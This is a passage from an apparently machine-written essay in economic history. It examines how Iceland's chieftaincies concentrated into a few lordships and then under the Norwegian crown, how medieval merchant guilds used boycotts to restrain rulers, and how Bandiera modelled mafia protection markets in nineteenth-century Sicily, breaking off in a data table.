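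The table shows what the Herfindahl index (the sum of squared shares) would have been at each date if all the holders had equal shares and none held a chieftaincy jointly.

| Date | Independent holders | Index if all were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 1050, Sigurðsson's estimate | 50 to 60 | 0.02 |
| From about 965, by law | 39 | 0.03 |
| After 1220 | about 7 | 0.14 |
| Late 1250s | 3 | 0.33 |
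| After 1264 | 1 (the king of Norway) | 1 |

The lords' real shares were unequal, and nobody knows how many farmers followed each one. If one of the last three lords had held half the country and the others a quarter each, the index would have been about 0.38, instead of the 0.33 that equal shares give.

The index was only about 0.14 for the whole country when it was already close to 1 for a farmer whose district had a single lord. Farmers lost most of their choice of lord around 1200, some sixty years before Iceland had a single ruler.

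### How the first lordships formed

*From Charismatic Power to State Power* (Jakobsson 2016) describes how lords took over several districts within about twenty years. By 1190 Guðmundr Þorvaldsson controlled two chieftaincies in Eyjafjörður, in the north. He used them to abolish the district's spring assembly, on the grounds that people might fight there. From then on one man always held both chieftaincies and ruled the district. Kolbeinn Tumason had become lord of neighbouring Skagafjörður a few years earlier, while still young, with the support of his mother and her second husband.

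Jón Loptsson was the arbitrator who had made Sturla lower his demand for 240 cows. His three sons each became a chieftain in the south in the 1190s, mainly through alliances with other important families. Sturla had been one of many chieftains in the west. After he died in 1183, his three sons, the Sturlungs, built a lordship there in less than a decade. Their mother, Guðný, obtained a chieftaincy for the eldest through her relationship with another chieftain.

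The new lords gained power mostly by inheriting chieftaincies, marrying into the families that owned them, or ruling on behalf of chieftains who remained the legal owners. Winning over individual farmers seems to have played a smaller part. The lords collected tolls in sheep and cheese, whereas farmers had earlier paid trivial sums for a chieftain's services.

Lordships with borders also made fighting more dangerous. While followers of rival chieftains lived side by side, a quarrel usually involved people with friends or relatives on both sides, who had good reason to stop it. Sigurðsson quotes a saga in which such men say they have a duty to step in because they are friends of both sides. Korecká (2025), in *Cultural Memory in the Icelandic Contemporary Sagas*, draws on Sigurðsson's earlier work and notes that this overlap shrank as power became territorial. The farmers' freedom to choose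 their chieftain had therefore helped to keep the peace by mixing the clients of rival protectors together, an effect Friedman leaves out of his argument about costs.

### The Age of the Sturlungs

The period from about 1220 to 1264 takes its name from the Sturlungs, who began it by fighting each other. Jakobsson finds it odd that families who had gained so much in less than thirty years would destroy one another instead of enjoying their gains. He suggests that the lordships were unstable because they had no basis in tradition or law.

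Snorri Sturluson, Sturla's son and Jón Loptsson's foster son, went to Norway in 1218. Earl Skúli, then the most powerful man there, was planning an expedition against Iceland because of clashes between Norwegian merchants and Jón's family. Snorri talked him out of it by offering to settle the matter as the king's representative, and went home with the title of royal vassal. Jakobsson thinks Snorri mainly wanted more power for himself.

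In the 1230s Snorri's nephew, Sturla Sighvatsson, made King Hákon of Norway a bolder offer, to pacify Iceland and rule all of it as the king's official. He attacked Snorri's son in 1236, and Snorri and his son left the country. Sturla then captured a southern lord, Gizurr Þorvaldsson, and made him swear allegiance. Gizurr escaped and allied with the lord of Skagafjörður, and in 1238 their army defeated the Sturlungs and killed Sturla and his father. Three years later Gizurr's men killed Snorri, who had returned from Norway against the king's orders.

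Sturla's brother Þórðr returned from Norway in 1242 to recover the family's position. He fought a naval battle in 1244 and won a battle on land in 1246, which made him ruler of the whole north, but Gizurr still opposed him from the south. Both men were retainers of King Hákon, so they sailed to Norway and asked him to decide between them. Hákon sent Þórðr back in 1247 to make the Icelanders subjects of the Norwegian king and kept Gizurr in Norway.

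Þórðr largely pacified the country, and for about three years he came closer than any other Icelander to being its only protector. But he did so on behalf of the king, who kept Þórðr's main rival abroad. When a bishop complained that Þórðr was working for himself, the king summoned him to Norway in 1250, and he went.

The king then divided the task among three men, including Gizurr. In 1253 a follower of Þórðr burned down Gizurr's farm and killed his wife and three sons. By 1258 the other two agents had died violently. Hákon had little choice but to rely on Gizurr again, and made him an earl.

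Antonsson writes that the three men who held all the chieftaincies in the late 1250s were beholden to King Hákon. Jakobsson's account suggests a looser tie, since the lords of the west and the east were not royal retainers in 1258. The king won over the western lord, Hrafn Oddsson, in 1261 by giving him another district. Chieftains and farmers in the north, the west and part of the south accepted Hákon as their ruler in 1262, and the rest of the country followed by 1264. The Icelanders agreed to pay him taxes, and he guaranteed shipping to and from Iceland.

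The leading families lost their independence but kept much of their position. In the 1270s Hrafn and the former lord of the east were the king's most important officials in Iceland. When the Icelanders renewed their agreement with the crown in 1302, they stipulated that royal offices go to families that had once held chieftaincies.

### The tithe and the church centres

In 1096 or 1097 the law council introduced a tithe, the first real tax in Iceland. Although "tithe" means a tenth, it took about 1 percent of a farmer's property each year. The bishop, the poor, the local church building and its priest each received a quarter. Because Icelanders built churches on private farms, the quarters for the building and the priest went to whoever owned the church. Between about 1120 and 1170, many leading families donated entire farms to their churches and went on running them. They paid no tithe on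 these church centres and collected it from their neighbours.

*The Decline and Fall of Private Law in Iceland* (Long 1994) argues from a libertarian standpoint that income from the tithe made the great families independent of their clients. A farmer who disliked his chieftain could pay his fee to another, but he could not choose which church received his tithe. Church owners therefore had an income however badly they behaved, and they used it to buy other men's chieftaincies.

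The timing is plausible, since the lordships appeared about ninety years after the tithe and families could have saved slowly until then. The amounts are harder to reconcile with Long's argument. *Islandzka dziesięcina w świetle teorii grup interesu* (Gogłoza 2019), an article in Polish on who gained from the tithe, gives the rates in the law code. Someone with property worth 600 ells of homespun cloth owed 6 ells a year. For comparison, a milk cow cost 72 to 100 ells around 1200. People with less property paid smaller amounts, which normally went entirely to the poor.

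If 30 farmers in a church owner's neighbourhood each paid a tithe of 6 ells, the owner's half came to 90 ells, or about one cow a year. He had to maintain the building and support a priest out of this. Richer farmers may have paid more, since Antonsson describes the tithe as 1 percent of everything a farmer owned. If the 30 farmers owned five times as much on average, the owner would have received about five cows a year. A chieftain could gain much more from a single lawsuit. Sturla's compensation for the wound to his face was 30 cows, even after it was reduced.

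Antonsson points out that church centres also brought their owners costs, and he thinks competition for them can hardly have been the main cause of the concentration. Gogłoza's objection seems more damaging to Long. Iceland had no police to collect the tithe, so a church owner needed other farmers' help to make a neighbour pay, and his income still depended partly on their goodwill.

The tithe's geographic effect may have mattered more than the money it raised. Farmers in a parish supported the same church whichever chieftains they followed, so the church's owner had a claim on everyone in a fixed area. Gogłoza thinks this helped make chieftains' power territorial. Vésteinsson (1996), in *The Christianisation of Iceland*, also concluded that involvement with the church helped chieftains gain authority and power. Antonsson accepts a version of this, in which the tithe gave the leading man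 in each region new ways to extend his influence. The tithe would then help explain which families rose and why they ended up with districts instead of scattered followers.

### The limit on new chieftaincies

Long's other explanation is the legal limit on the number of chieftaincies. When a great family absorbed a chieftaincy, no one could found a new one to replace it. Long thought that buying up chieftaincies would have failed without this limit.

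The limit helps to explain why nothing reversed the rise of the lordships. Newcomers who wanted to buy a share of an existing chieftaincy needed a willing seller, and a family that held every chieftaincy in its district had little reason to sell. The limit can't explain why the lordships appeared in the late twelfth century, because it was much older than they were.

If Sigurðsson's estimate of 50 to 60 is right, however, the limit did not bind anyone before the middle of the eleventh century. A new chieftaincy also might not have survived next to a great lord. A local mutual-aid association of farmers might have set one up, as Long imagined. Judging by Konrad and Skaperdas's model, such a group would have had to spend most of its time on defence. It might have survived in 1100, when its neighbours were ordinary chieftains, but probably not in 1230, when they had armies.

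### The ban of 1190 and the lord as peacemaker

A list from 1143 shows that almost half of Iceland's chieftains were also priests. In 1190 the archbishop in Trondheim, who was responsible for Iceland, forbade priests to hold secular offices such as chieftaincies. Jakobsson (2009), in *The Process of State-Formation in Medieval Iceland*, argues that separating the two careers strengthened some families at the expense of others, although the church had not intended this. In the west, sons of two chieftain families chose the church, which made it easier for the Sturlungs to gain power there.

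This explanation fits the rush of new lordships in the 1190s better than any other. It cannot explain the earliest ones, because by 1190 Kolbeinn already ruled Skagafjörður and Guðmundr had his two chieftaincies. A family could also obey the ban and stay in politics by making one son a priest and another a chieftain. Vésteinsson found that by the mid-thirteenth century the priesthood had become a career for younger and illegitimate sons, which suggests that many families did this.

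Jakobsson also thinks the church changed what people expected of a powerful man. Clerics taught that a Christian ruler had a duty to keep the peace in his lands, so a chieftain who took over his neighbours' chieftaincies could present this as a public service. Guðmundr's reason for abolishing the spring assembly is an early example. Jakobsson calls that reason a pretext, but pretexts matter where a lord needs farmers to accept him. Friedman's argument that protectors would not become a government relied on people believing that seizing power is wrong. In Iceland that belief seems to have weakened just as some families became able to seize power.

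### The king of Norway

Norwegian patronage came too late to explain how 39 chieftaincies passed to a handful of families. Snorri Sturluson became a vassal of the Norwegian king around 1220, when lordships already covered most of the country. Patronage is, however, the best explanation for how the last few lords gave way to a single ruler.

According to Sigurðsson, King Hákon made as many chieftains as possible his retainers, and they gradually handed him their chieftaincies in return for his support. Retainers also had to let the king or his appointees judge their disputes with each other. In quarrels with other chieftains, they could ask for the king's verdict, and one of them first did so in 1242.

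Long blames Hákon for encouraging conflict and then offering to end it. Korecká puts more weight on the Icelandic leaders, who approached the king because they needed someone to settle their disputes. She notes that as chieftains grew more powerful, only an even more influential arbitrator could bring them to terms. This seems to be an important effect of consolidation. When Einarr and Sturla fought in 1171, two stronger chieftains could judge between them. By 1246 no chieftain in Iceland was stronger than Þórðr or Gizurr, so the obvious arbitrator was a foreign king.

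The king still needed the farmers' cooperation. In the 1250s the farmers of Borgarfjörður refused to follow the man he had appointed over them, and Gizurr was reluctant even to mention taxes to the farmers who supported him. Farmers could no longer choose among several chieftains, but they could make a lord's position very difficult by refusing to cooperate. Jakobsson (2009) thinks they eventually accepted a monarch because pitched battles and constant raids on farms made him seem their only hope of peace.

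### A trend older than the tithe

If Sigurðsson is right that chieftaincies were disappearing from the middle of the eleventh century, the process began before the tithe, the ban and the king's involvement, which could only have sped it up. If Karlsson is right that the number stayed at about 39 until well after 1097, explanations that start with the church seem much more plausible. The present evidence probably can't settle the question, because the answer depends on how far we trust sagas written two centuries or more after the events.

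A long trend would also need its own cause. Farmers may have preferred chieftains who won their disputes, as Sigurðsson's work on arbitration suggests, so that weak chieftains gradually lost their followers. This would be a slow version of Nozick's spiral. Another possible cause is intermarriage among the leading families, since marriage and inheritance can combine chieftaincies even if no farmer switches chieftains. Almost every important man in the wars after 1220 was related, by blood or marriage, to Gizurr Hallsson's family or the Sturlungs, and usually to both.

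The causes probably worked at different stages. Marriage, inheritance and perhaps the preference for winners brought chieftaincies into fewer hands, the parishes gave the leading families territories, and the fixed number of chieftaincies kept newcomers out. The ban of 1190 then removed some competitors, and the king absorbed the few who remained. This sequence is more convincing than Long's claim that the system worked for three hundred years and broke down only in the last thirty. Although the violence came late, the loss of competition that he thought caused it began at least forty years earlier.

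### Nozick, Friedman and the rival lords

Iceland gives limited support to Nozick's prediction that a single protector would win. It had dozens of chieftains for at least two centuries, although farmers could leave those who lost. When the number fell, Iceland reached his other outcome, in which each protector dominates its own district. Clients' choice alone did not produce a single provider, and the final step required a king whose wealth and soldiers came from outside the Icelandic market. One of the lords might eventually have beaten the rest without him, since Þórðr and Gizurr were already the two strongest in 1246, but we can't know.

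Friedman can point to the same two centuries as evidence that many protectors can last, and to the fact that the worst wars came after most farmers had lost their choice, roughly as he would predict from his argument about clients. But the right to leave did not stop chieftains from combining their chieftaincies until leaving was pointless. A farmer could reject his own chieftain, but he had no say when the other chieftains he might have joined married their daughters to lords or let lords rule in their names. Friedman can partly excuse this outcome because the law limited new chieftaincies, whereas his agencies face free entry. But the chieftains themselves made that law, much as Cowen and Sutter would have expected.

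Like the lords in Konrad and Skaperdas's model, Iceland's thirteenth-century lords held territories, took tolls from the farmers and spent much of what they gained on fighting each other. But the model assumes that new lords keep arriving, whereas in Iceland hardly anyone replaced the lords who fell. The model's account of how such conflicts end fits Iceland better. Like the clans of Genoa, the Icelandic lords turned to an outsider to keep the peace, but their outsider was strong enough to take over.

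## Merchant guilds: whether organised customers can restrain a protector

Icelandic farmers mostly left their chieftains one at a time, but in the 1250s the farmers of Borgarfjörður jointly refused to follow the man the Norwegian king had appointed over them. Merchants elsewhere in medieval Europe organised such refusals through their guilds. If the ruler of a foreign town robbed or neglected some of them, the guild threatened to withdraw all its members' trade.

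The armed protector was usually the ruler, and the guild was an association of his customers. Guilds are therefore better evidence of how customers can restrain a protector than of how protectors compete.

### A ruler's promise

Foreign merchants had good reason to worry about their safety. In or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused an English trader of not repaying a loan. The English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, beat them, put six of them in the stocks and carried off their silver cups and money. In Constantinople, Pisans attacked the Genoese quarter in 1162, Venetians destroyed it in 1171, and a mob destroyed all the Italian quarters in 1182.

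A ruler who wanted trade could promise to prevent such attacks. But once the merchants had arrived, he could gain by seizing some of their goods or spending less on guards. The merchants could seldom fight him, because from the eleventh century to the fifteenth, stone castles made towns much easier to defend than to attack.

In 1994 the economists Avner Greif and Paul Milgrom and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that guilds had solved this problem. Greif (2006) restated their model and historical cases in a book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

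### Why one merchant's boycott is not enough

In the model, traders visit a town every year. The ruler collects a tax τ on each unit of value they trade and spends c protecting it. If he leaves some traders unprotected, he still collects their tax but saves the cost of protecting them. The total value of trade rises with the number of traders until it reaches a peak, which is the efficient level in the model. Near the peak, another trader adds almost nothing to the total.

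Suppose x traders do business worth 200x − x² coins a year. Trade then peaks at 10,000 coins, with 100 traders. The ruler taxes this trade at 7 percent and spends 6 percent of its value on protection, so he makes a profit of 100 coins a year. He values a coin received next year at 0.9 of a coin today, so an income of one coin a year, starting next year, is worth 9 coins to him now.

If the ruler leaves one trader unprotected, he saves 6 coins. That trader never returns, and total trade falls from 10,000 coins to 9,999. The ruler's profit falls by 0.01 coins a year, a loss with a present value of only 0.09 coins. The table compares this with larger boycotts.

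| Whom the ruler cheats | Who stays away afterwards | Coins saved now | Future profit lost, in today's coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trader | Only that trader | 6 | 0.09 |
| One trader | That trader and four friends | 6 | 2.25 |
| Half the traders | The 50 he cheated | 300 | 225 |
| Half the traders | All 100 | 300 | 900 |

Only the complete boycott makes cheating unprofitable for the ruler. In a town this small, a trader with eight loyal friends could also deter the ruler from cheating him. But the model has so many small traders that no fixed number of friends is enough at the peak.

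If everyone will leave, the ruler stays honest when

c ≤ γ(τ − c), where γ = δ/(1 − δ)

Here δ is the value today of a coin received next year, so γ is 9 in the example and the condition is 6 ≤ 9 × (7 − 6). It simplifies to c ≤ δτ, so next year's tax, at today's value, must at least cover this year's cost of protection. A ruler who taxes very lightly is therefore hard to trust, because he has little to lose. With a complete boycott, a tax of about 6.7 percent would keep this ruler honest. If each trader could threaten only his own departure, protecting 90 traders would take a tax of about 9.7 percent, and no tax would protect 100.

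A boycott is hard to sustain because it makes each trader valuable to the ruler again. The first trader to return to the empty town would do 199 coins of business, almost twice as much as he did when a hundred traders came. The ruler would save about 12 coins by cheating him but lose future profits worth about 18, so the trader can believe the ruler's promises. The same is true until 50 traders have returned. If half the traders keep coming, the ruler loses only 225 coins, so cheating the other half is profitable.

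Greif and his co-authors concluded that a guild might have to punish members who broke its boycott. Many guilds could do this because they controlled trade at home. A member could lose his exclusive rights to sell in his own town and his exemption from its tolls. Under Flemish rules of 1240, anyone who defied a guild's ban could not sell, lodge or eat with the other merchants.

Genoa's board of overseas trade similarly enforced a boycott of Tabriz, in Persia. In 1343 a merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill on his way to China and went home by the shortest road, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to the board, which acquitted Gentile because he had been forced to take that route and had carried no merchandise.

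### The embargoes

Merchants sometimes organised boycotts without a formal guild. Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged a group of Jewish traders a 10 percent tariff instead of the 5 percent that Islamic law specified. They sent their goods to Tunisia, and after a year he gave in.

The Tabriz boycott began in 1340, when the ruler confiscated the goods of many Genoese. Four years later his ambassadors promised to repay everything, and Genoese traders hurried back. They were then robbed, and many were killed, with losses of 200,000 lire. A later ruler invited the Italians to return but could not give them the guarantees they wanted. The city of Genoa could discipline its own merchants, but the boycott still did not make the ruler's promise reliable.

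Greif gives most attention to the German towns. Their merchants in Bruges, the great market of Flanders, belonged to a Kontor, an office and association open to any German trader in the city. Bruges kept breaking its promises to foreigners, and in 1280 the Germans and most of the others moved their business to Aardenburg. They returned two years later under a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans. Greif attributes this to the Kontor's lack of power over merchants who were still in Germany and might trade with Bruges during the next boycott.

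After Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, a group of German towns stopped exporting grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway. They posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. Norway suffered a famine and made amends. Bremen had refused to take part, so the other towns expelled its merchants from every Kontor.

The Germans boycotted Bruges again from 1307 to 1309, this time alone, and for about fifty years afterwards the town kept its word. In 1356 the German towns held their first general assembly, or Diet, and put the Kontor under its authority. A third boycott began in 1358, after Bruges refused to compensate the Germans for losses in a war between England and France. Any town or merchant that disobeyed now faced permanent exclusion. Bruges tried to tempt Cologne with trading privileges, but Cologne refused them, and in 1360 Bruges came to terms.

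Bruges after 1282 is the most useful of these cases, because the town dealt with several groups of foreign merchants at once and behaved worse towards the group that was less able to act together. But other differences between the groups, such as what each had to sell, could also have mattered.

Greif also points to the growth of trade after security agreements. Genoa's trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before 1160, and reached 1,057 lire after a treaty of 1161 that secured Genoese property and slightly reduced customs. But he explains that the treaty held because Genoa and the North African ruler were political allies. The increase in trade is therefore evidence that safety was valuable, but not that a guild provided it.

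### Guilds as monopolies that rulers sold

The economists Roberta Dessí and Sheilagh Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, reject most of this account. They argue that guilds were cartels of traders that kept other people out of business and shared the profits with rulers.

In this model, a ruler wants to tax trade but cannot tell good years from bad ones. Suppose he could collect 200 coins in a good year and 100 in a bad one, with each equally likely. He sends a tax collector, who can always claim the year was bad, hand over 100 coins and keep the rest. If the collector were rich, the ruler could make him pay in advance for the right to collect taxes, but most collectors had little money.

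A merchant guild has money to pay in advance, so the ruler can give it a monopoly of local trade in return for 50 coins at the start of each year and 100 at the end. The total of 150 coins a year is the average of everything he could have collected. At first the guild earns only enough to pay him. Once it has driven out the merchants who might replace it, it can bargain for a share of the profits. Its customers pay higher prices throughout.

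Dessí and Ogilvie offer four kinds of evidence. Most guilds consisted of merchants who traded in and around their own town, and they got their privileges from their own rulers. Guilds made trade more dangerous by fighting each other, as the Pisans and Genoese did in Messina in 1129. Most large ports had several foreign guilds, so a boycott by one left the others trading. And guilds everywhere gave rulers money, loans or military help in exchange for privileges.

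The first point shows that the need for safety abroad cannot explain most guilds, but Greif did not claim that it could. The second is compatible with his theory, because a guild may make its own members safer and everyone else less safe. The payments do not settle the question either, since in the 1994 model a ruler behaves well only because trade brings him money.

The third objection is stronger. By the 1320s seven foreign guilds had privileges in Cyprus, although it was not among the busiest trading centres of the Mediterranean. When the Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians went on trading there. Smugglers weakened the boycott of Bruges in 1358, and the rulers of Flanders later rewarded the chief boycott-breakers, the merchants of Kampen and Nuremberg, with extensive privileges. Even so, Dessí and Ogilvie accept that a partial boycott by a large group could hurt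 a town, and Flanders did suffer from the 1358 boycott.

Merchants also often relied on warships. In 1231 the ruler of Ceuta, in North Africa, confiscated Genoese goods, and the Genoese fleet attacked him. Venice likewise threatened rulers who broke their agreements. In these cases the merchants' home city was a second protector, and fear of its navy may have restrained rulers more than fear of losing the merchants' trade.

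Greif and his co-authors asked why a powerful ruler would help foreigners organise if their guild were only a cartel. Dessí and Ogilvie answer that foreign guilds brought in money and weakened local guilds. In the 1420s the sultan of Egypt gave new privileges to the Venetians and recognised the Florentines, partly to weaken Alexandria's own merchant association.

Rulers also liked to have many foreign guilds. In 1257 the rulers of Jerusalem told the merchants of Ancona to trade under their own guild instead of posing as Genoese or Venetians, and around 1299 the rulers of Cyprus encouraged the Provençal merchants to divide into three guilds. Larger guilds could have made stronger threats, which would have made the rulers' promises more believable, so preferring many guilds makes more sense if the rulers wanted cheap bargains and several sources of income.

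### Boycotts that end with compensation

In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (2011), the economists Nils-Henrik von der Fehr and David Harbord accept that boycotts could protect merchants but doubt that guilds had to force their members to join in. They first question whether the ruler gains as much from cheating as the 1994 model assumes. In the example, he saves 6 percent of an average trader's business, but the hundredth trader adds only one coin to total trade. If the ruler can save only the cost of protecting that extra coin, he saves 0.06 coins and loses 0.09, so he has no reason to cheat and traders do not need a guild.

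This objection holds for a ruler who hires too few guards, but not for one who seizes goods, because a confiscated cargo is worth its full price however little its owner added to the town's total trade. Tabriz confiscated goods, so the original assumption fits that case better.

*On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2018) gives more weight to compensation. Guilds usually called a boycott only after a ruler had refused to pay for members' losses, and they ended it when he paid. The ruler can therefore get all his trade back by paying a known amount, which changes how he treats merchants who break the boycott.

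Suppose the protector has cheated half of his 100 traders, and the guild demands 333 coins, which is what he saved by cheating them plus interest. Fifty other traders offer to come during the boycott. If he protects them and never settles with the guild, he makes 75 coins a year, worth 750 in all. If he instead takes their tax of 525 coins, leaves them unprotected, and settles with the guild next year, he gains the equivalent of 1,125 coins after paying the compensation. The traders can work this out, so they stay away, and the guild has nobody to punish for breaking the boycott. The boycott is therefore self-enforcing, in the sense used earlier for agreements between protectors.

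The argument holds only if the guild restricts its membership. The guild must boycott the town only on behalf of its members and do nothing for outsiders or boycott-breakers. The ruler must be able to protect members and ignore everyone else. If the guild defended every merchant, too many would come.

However, a guild that can limit its numbers may not want trade to reach its peak. In the example, average business per trader falls with every newcomer, so existing members would like as few colleagues as possible. They could not keep the number below 50, because the ruler can deal honestly with that many traders one by one. But a guild of 50 would produce no more trade than having no guild at all. Von der Fehr and Harbord suggest that the guild might admit more merchants in exchange for lower taxes. Their theory partly reconciles the other two, since a guild's power to exclude people can support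 both safety and monopoly.

### What happened to those who broke ranks

The three accounts differ most clearly over what happened to merchants who broke a boycott. If Greif is right, their guild punished them. If von der Fehr and Harbord are right, the ruler cheated them. If Dessí and Ogilvie are right, many of them did well.

Expulsion looks like a weak punishment. Bremen's merchants traded successfully outside the league for 74 years, using their own connections in Scandinavia, Flanders and England, and did not ask to return until 1358. Von der Fehr and Harbord found no other German town that the league expelled for refusing to join a boycott. When the Prussian towns refused to boycott Flanders in 1388, the league deliberately did not punish them. Von der Fehr and Harbord also cite a study of the court rolls of the St Ives fair in England from 1270 to 1324, which found no sign that merchants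 threatened to ostracise cheats or debtors.

The absence of punishments is not conclusive, because a threat that works need not be carried out. But several towns defied boycotts, so the threat did not work very well on towns. Its effect on individual merchants is harder to judge because few records of their disobedience survive.

The same episodes fit poorly with von der Fehr and Harbord's theory. In 1388 the Prussians received special concessions and traded in Flanders throughout the boycott, and Kampen and Nuremberg were also rewarded. The theory predicts that they would be cheated, but it seems none of them were. It makes an exception for a rival guild that can organise its own boycott, and a group of Prussian towns might qualify. If so, the theory explains why single merchants stayed loyal, but is of little use for cases where a large part of the league leaves.

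The compensation is better documented. Bruges paid German merchants 4,111 Flemish pounds in 1360, 11,100 in 1392 for confiscated goods, and 8,000 in 1438 after the murder of Germans in the nearby port of Sluis. It is hard to explain why a ruler's town paid foreigners such sums if guilds had only sold monopoly profits to rulers. The payments suggest that organised customers could make a protector pay for his failures, at least when they brought him a great deal of trade, though they also show that he kept failing.

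A more helpful comparison would be between merchants who had guilds and similar merchants, in the same town at the same time, who had only personal letters of safe conduct. Dessí and Ogilvie say there is no evidence that guarantees to guilds made trade safer overall than guarantees to individuals. Greif would presumably reply that the difference appears only once trade is large, which makes the comparison harder to find.

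### The Hanse and the territorial states

The customers consolidated more than the protectors did. An Italian city such as Genoa or Venice was large enough to act as a guild by itself, because few ports could ignore its trade. Most German towns were small, so they joined together in a league, the Hanse. It grew out of associations of merchants abroad and became a confederation of towns. It eventually linked the merchant guilds of about 70 cities, with 130 others attached more loosely.

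The Hanse lasted from the middle of the twelfth century to the middle of the seventeenth and never came under a single ruler. The Diet could order a boycott, but each town decided whether it was worth joining. In 1438 the Prussian towns refused to support a blockade of the Low Countries, and the towns that had started it had to give in. In 1451 the Prussians and Cologne opposed another boycott of Flanders, and the league reduced it to a ban on Flemish goods and trade.

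The towns of the Hanse cooperated for centuries, if unreliably, which gives some support to Caplan and Stringham, who had cited merchant guilds in their argument with Cowen and Sutter. Bremen prospered after the Hanse expelled it, which counts against Cowen and Sutter's view that a network's power to expel members would hold it together. They were more accurate about newcomers. In 1368 the Hanse obtained privileges over the fair at Skåne, the main international market of the Baltic, and used them to shut out English and Scottish merchants. From the mid-fourteenth century it admitted new towns only when this suited the existing ones. Greif also says that the Hanse crushed competing groups of traders once it had secured its members' safety.

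None of this made the Hanse the ruler of the towns where its members traded. Territorial states took over the protection of trade instead. English kings, for example, made agreements with the Hanse and enforced embargoes on behalf of English merchants. As in Iceland, the new protectors had built up their power outside the arrangement they replaced, in this case largely through the wars and conquests that Tilly described.

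Greif holds that merchants needed guilds less as states became able to guarantee their safety. Dessí and Ogilvie object that most European rulers could guarantee it by about 1500, yet guilds declined quickly only in England and the Netherlands, whose armies and bureaucracies were not especially advanced. Those two countries had found better ways to tax and borrow, so they no longer needed to sell privileges. In France, Spain, Austria, Italy and Germany, rulers kept selling them, and merchant guilds survived until the eighteenth or nineteenth century. The timing supports Dessí and Ogilvie's explanation of why guilds lasted so long. It is weaker evidence about why merchants had formed them abroad, since Greif also thought that many guilds stopped being useful for restraining rulers and became monopolies.

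## Sicily: whether cooperating protectors merge into one firm

Territorial states took over the protection of trade from the guilds, but some could not police their own countryside. In nineteenth-century Sicily the government ended the barons' rule before it had enough police to replace their guards, and many small protectors took over the guards' work. Their successors, the mafia families, later set up a joint Commission to settle disputes and control killings. Sicily is therefore a good test of Cowen's argument that protectors who can cooperate can also collude, and of whether colluding protectors then merge.

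### Guards without barons

In 1800 barons ruled about three quarters of Sicily's villages, and each kept armed men to guard his fields and control the peasants. The government abolished feudalism in 1812. Later reforms ended the eldest son's right to inherit everything, let creditors seize land for debts, and transferred church and public land to private owners. Oriana Bandiera's *Land Reform, the Market for Protection* (2002) cites an estimate that the number of large landowners rose from 2,000 in 1812 to 20,000 in 1860.

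The police gave these owners little help. The whole island usually had fewer than 350 policemen, and many were former bandits who colluded with their old colleagues. The fields were also empty at night, because the owners lived in cities and the labourers lived in towns, where farmers hired them by the day. Cattle theft was the most common crime.

The barons' former guards could now work for anyone, and people who wanted their services had to deal with them as equals. Franchetti, whom Bandiera quotes, wrote in 1876 that violence, like wealth, "became accessible to a greater number of people".

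Gambetta adds a reason why one protector tended to create demand for another. A mafioso who vouches for a horse dealer could vouch for every dealer in the market. But dealers could then avoid paying him and still benefit from the market's good reputation. He could not watch every sale, and buyers might start to think that the dealers were honest on their own. So he vouches for a few dealers and steers buyers away from the rest. The excluded dealers gain little by selling better horses, and have to find another mafioso or become mafiosi themselves.

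Each protector also wanted to be the only one in his area. Gambetta thinks mafiosi favoured things that are easy to monopolise, such as water in dry regions, auctions, ports and building work.

### Sending thieves to the neighbours

Bandiera argues that dividing up the land increased the demand for protection, even though there was no more to steal than before, because a guard mainly diverts thieves to someone else's property rather than stopping them from stealing.

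Suppose ten landowners each have a harvest worth 100 coins, and thieves steal one harvest a year. If nobody has a guard, the thieves choose at random and each owner loses 10 coins on average. If one owner hires a feared mafioso, the thieves choose among the other nine, whose average loss rises to about 11 coins. Once nine owners have hired him, the last owner is certain to lose all 100. If the last owner hires him too, no harvest is unguarded, so the thieves choose at random among all ten again and each owner's average loss returns to 10 coins.

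At a price of 9 coins, each owner is better off buying protection, whatever the others do. But if they all buy it, each pays 9 coins and still loses 10. The clients are in a prisoner's dilemma like the one that firms face in price-fixing. Once the others have bought protection, the mafioso can charge the last owner up to 90 coins.

In Bandiera's full model the owners bid against each other, which lets the mafia collect the higher price from all of them. Each owner has to offer as much as the others together would pay to leave him out. With ten owners, the other nine would each save 10 coins if the thieves robbed only him, so he has to pay 90. If the land yields Y in total, n owners hold equal shares and the mafia can guard at most a fraction g of the harvest, the mafia's income is

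(n − 1)(1 − g)Y

until n reaches 1/(1 − g), after which it stays at gY. The table uses a total harvest of 1,000 coins, of which the mafia can guard nine tenths.

| Owners | Harvest of each | Payment by each | Mafia's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 500 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 80 | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 900 |
| 20 | 50 | 45 | 900 |

A single owner has no neighbours to outbid, so he pays only the cost of the guards, which the model sets at zero. Dividing the same land among ten owners brings the mafia 900 coins and leaves the owners with nothing on average after payments and thefts. Real owners kept something, so the direction of the change is more believable than the amounts.

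The mafia also earns most if its protection is imperfect. If guards stopped every theft, no owner would gain from having a neighbour excluded, and the payments would fall to zero. With ten owners, the mafia's best choice is to guard nine tenths of the harvest. This supports Gambetta's suspicion that a protector gains from letting some crime continue.

Guarding an estate could take very little work. An estate manager told the anthropologist Anton Blok, whom Bandiera quotes, that cattle thefts stopped when the estate hired a mafioso as its guard. The guard drew a yearly salary and seldom visited, but he let people know that he was watching the place.

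Bandiera's model has only one protector in each town, and clients compete for its protection, whereas in Friedman's account protectors compete for clients. Bandiera justifies assuming a single protector by noting that rival groups fought over territory rather than cutting prices, so a landowner dealt with one group at a time. The model therefore explains why a local monopoly could be so profitable, but not why each monopoly remained limited to one town.

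### Land, lemons and peasant leagues

Bandiera tested the model on seventy towns in western Sicily, using a parliamentary survey of 1881. She scored the prosecutors' descriptions of the mafia from 0 to 3. Caltabellotta scored 1 because its prosecutor wrote that the mafia existed "to a very limited extent", and Favara scored 3 because its prosecutor wrote that it ruled "as a king". The towns' mayors had reported whether most land was in small, medium or large holdings.

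| Mafia activity | Towns with mostly small or medium holdings | Towns with mostly large holdings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 9 |
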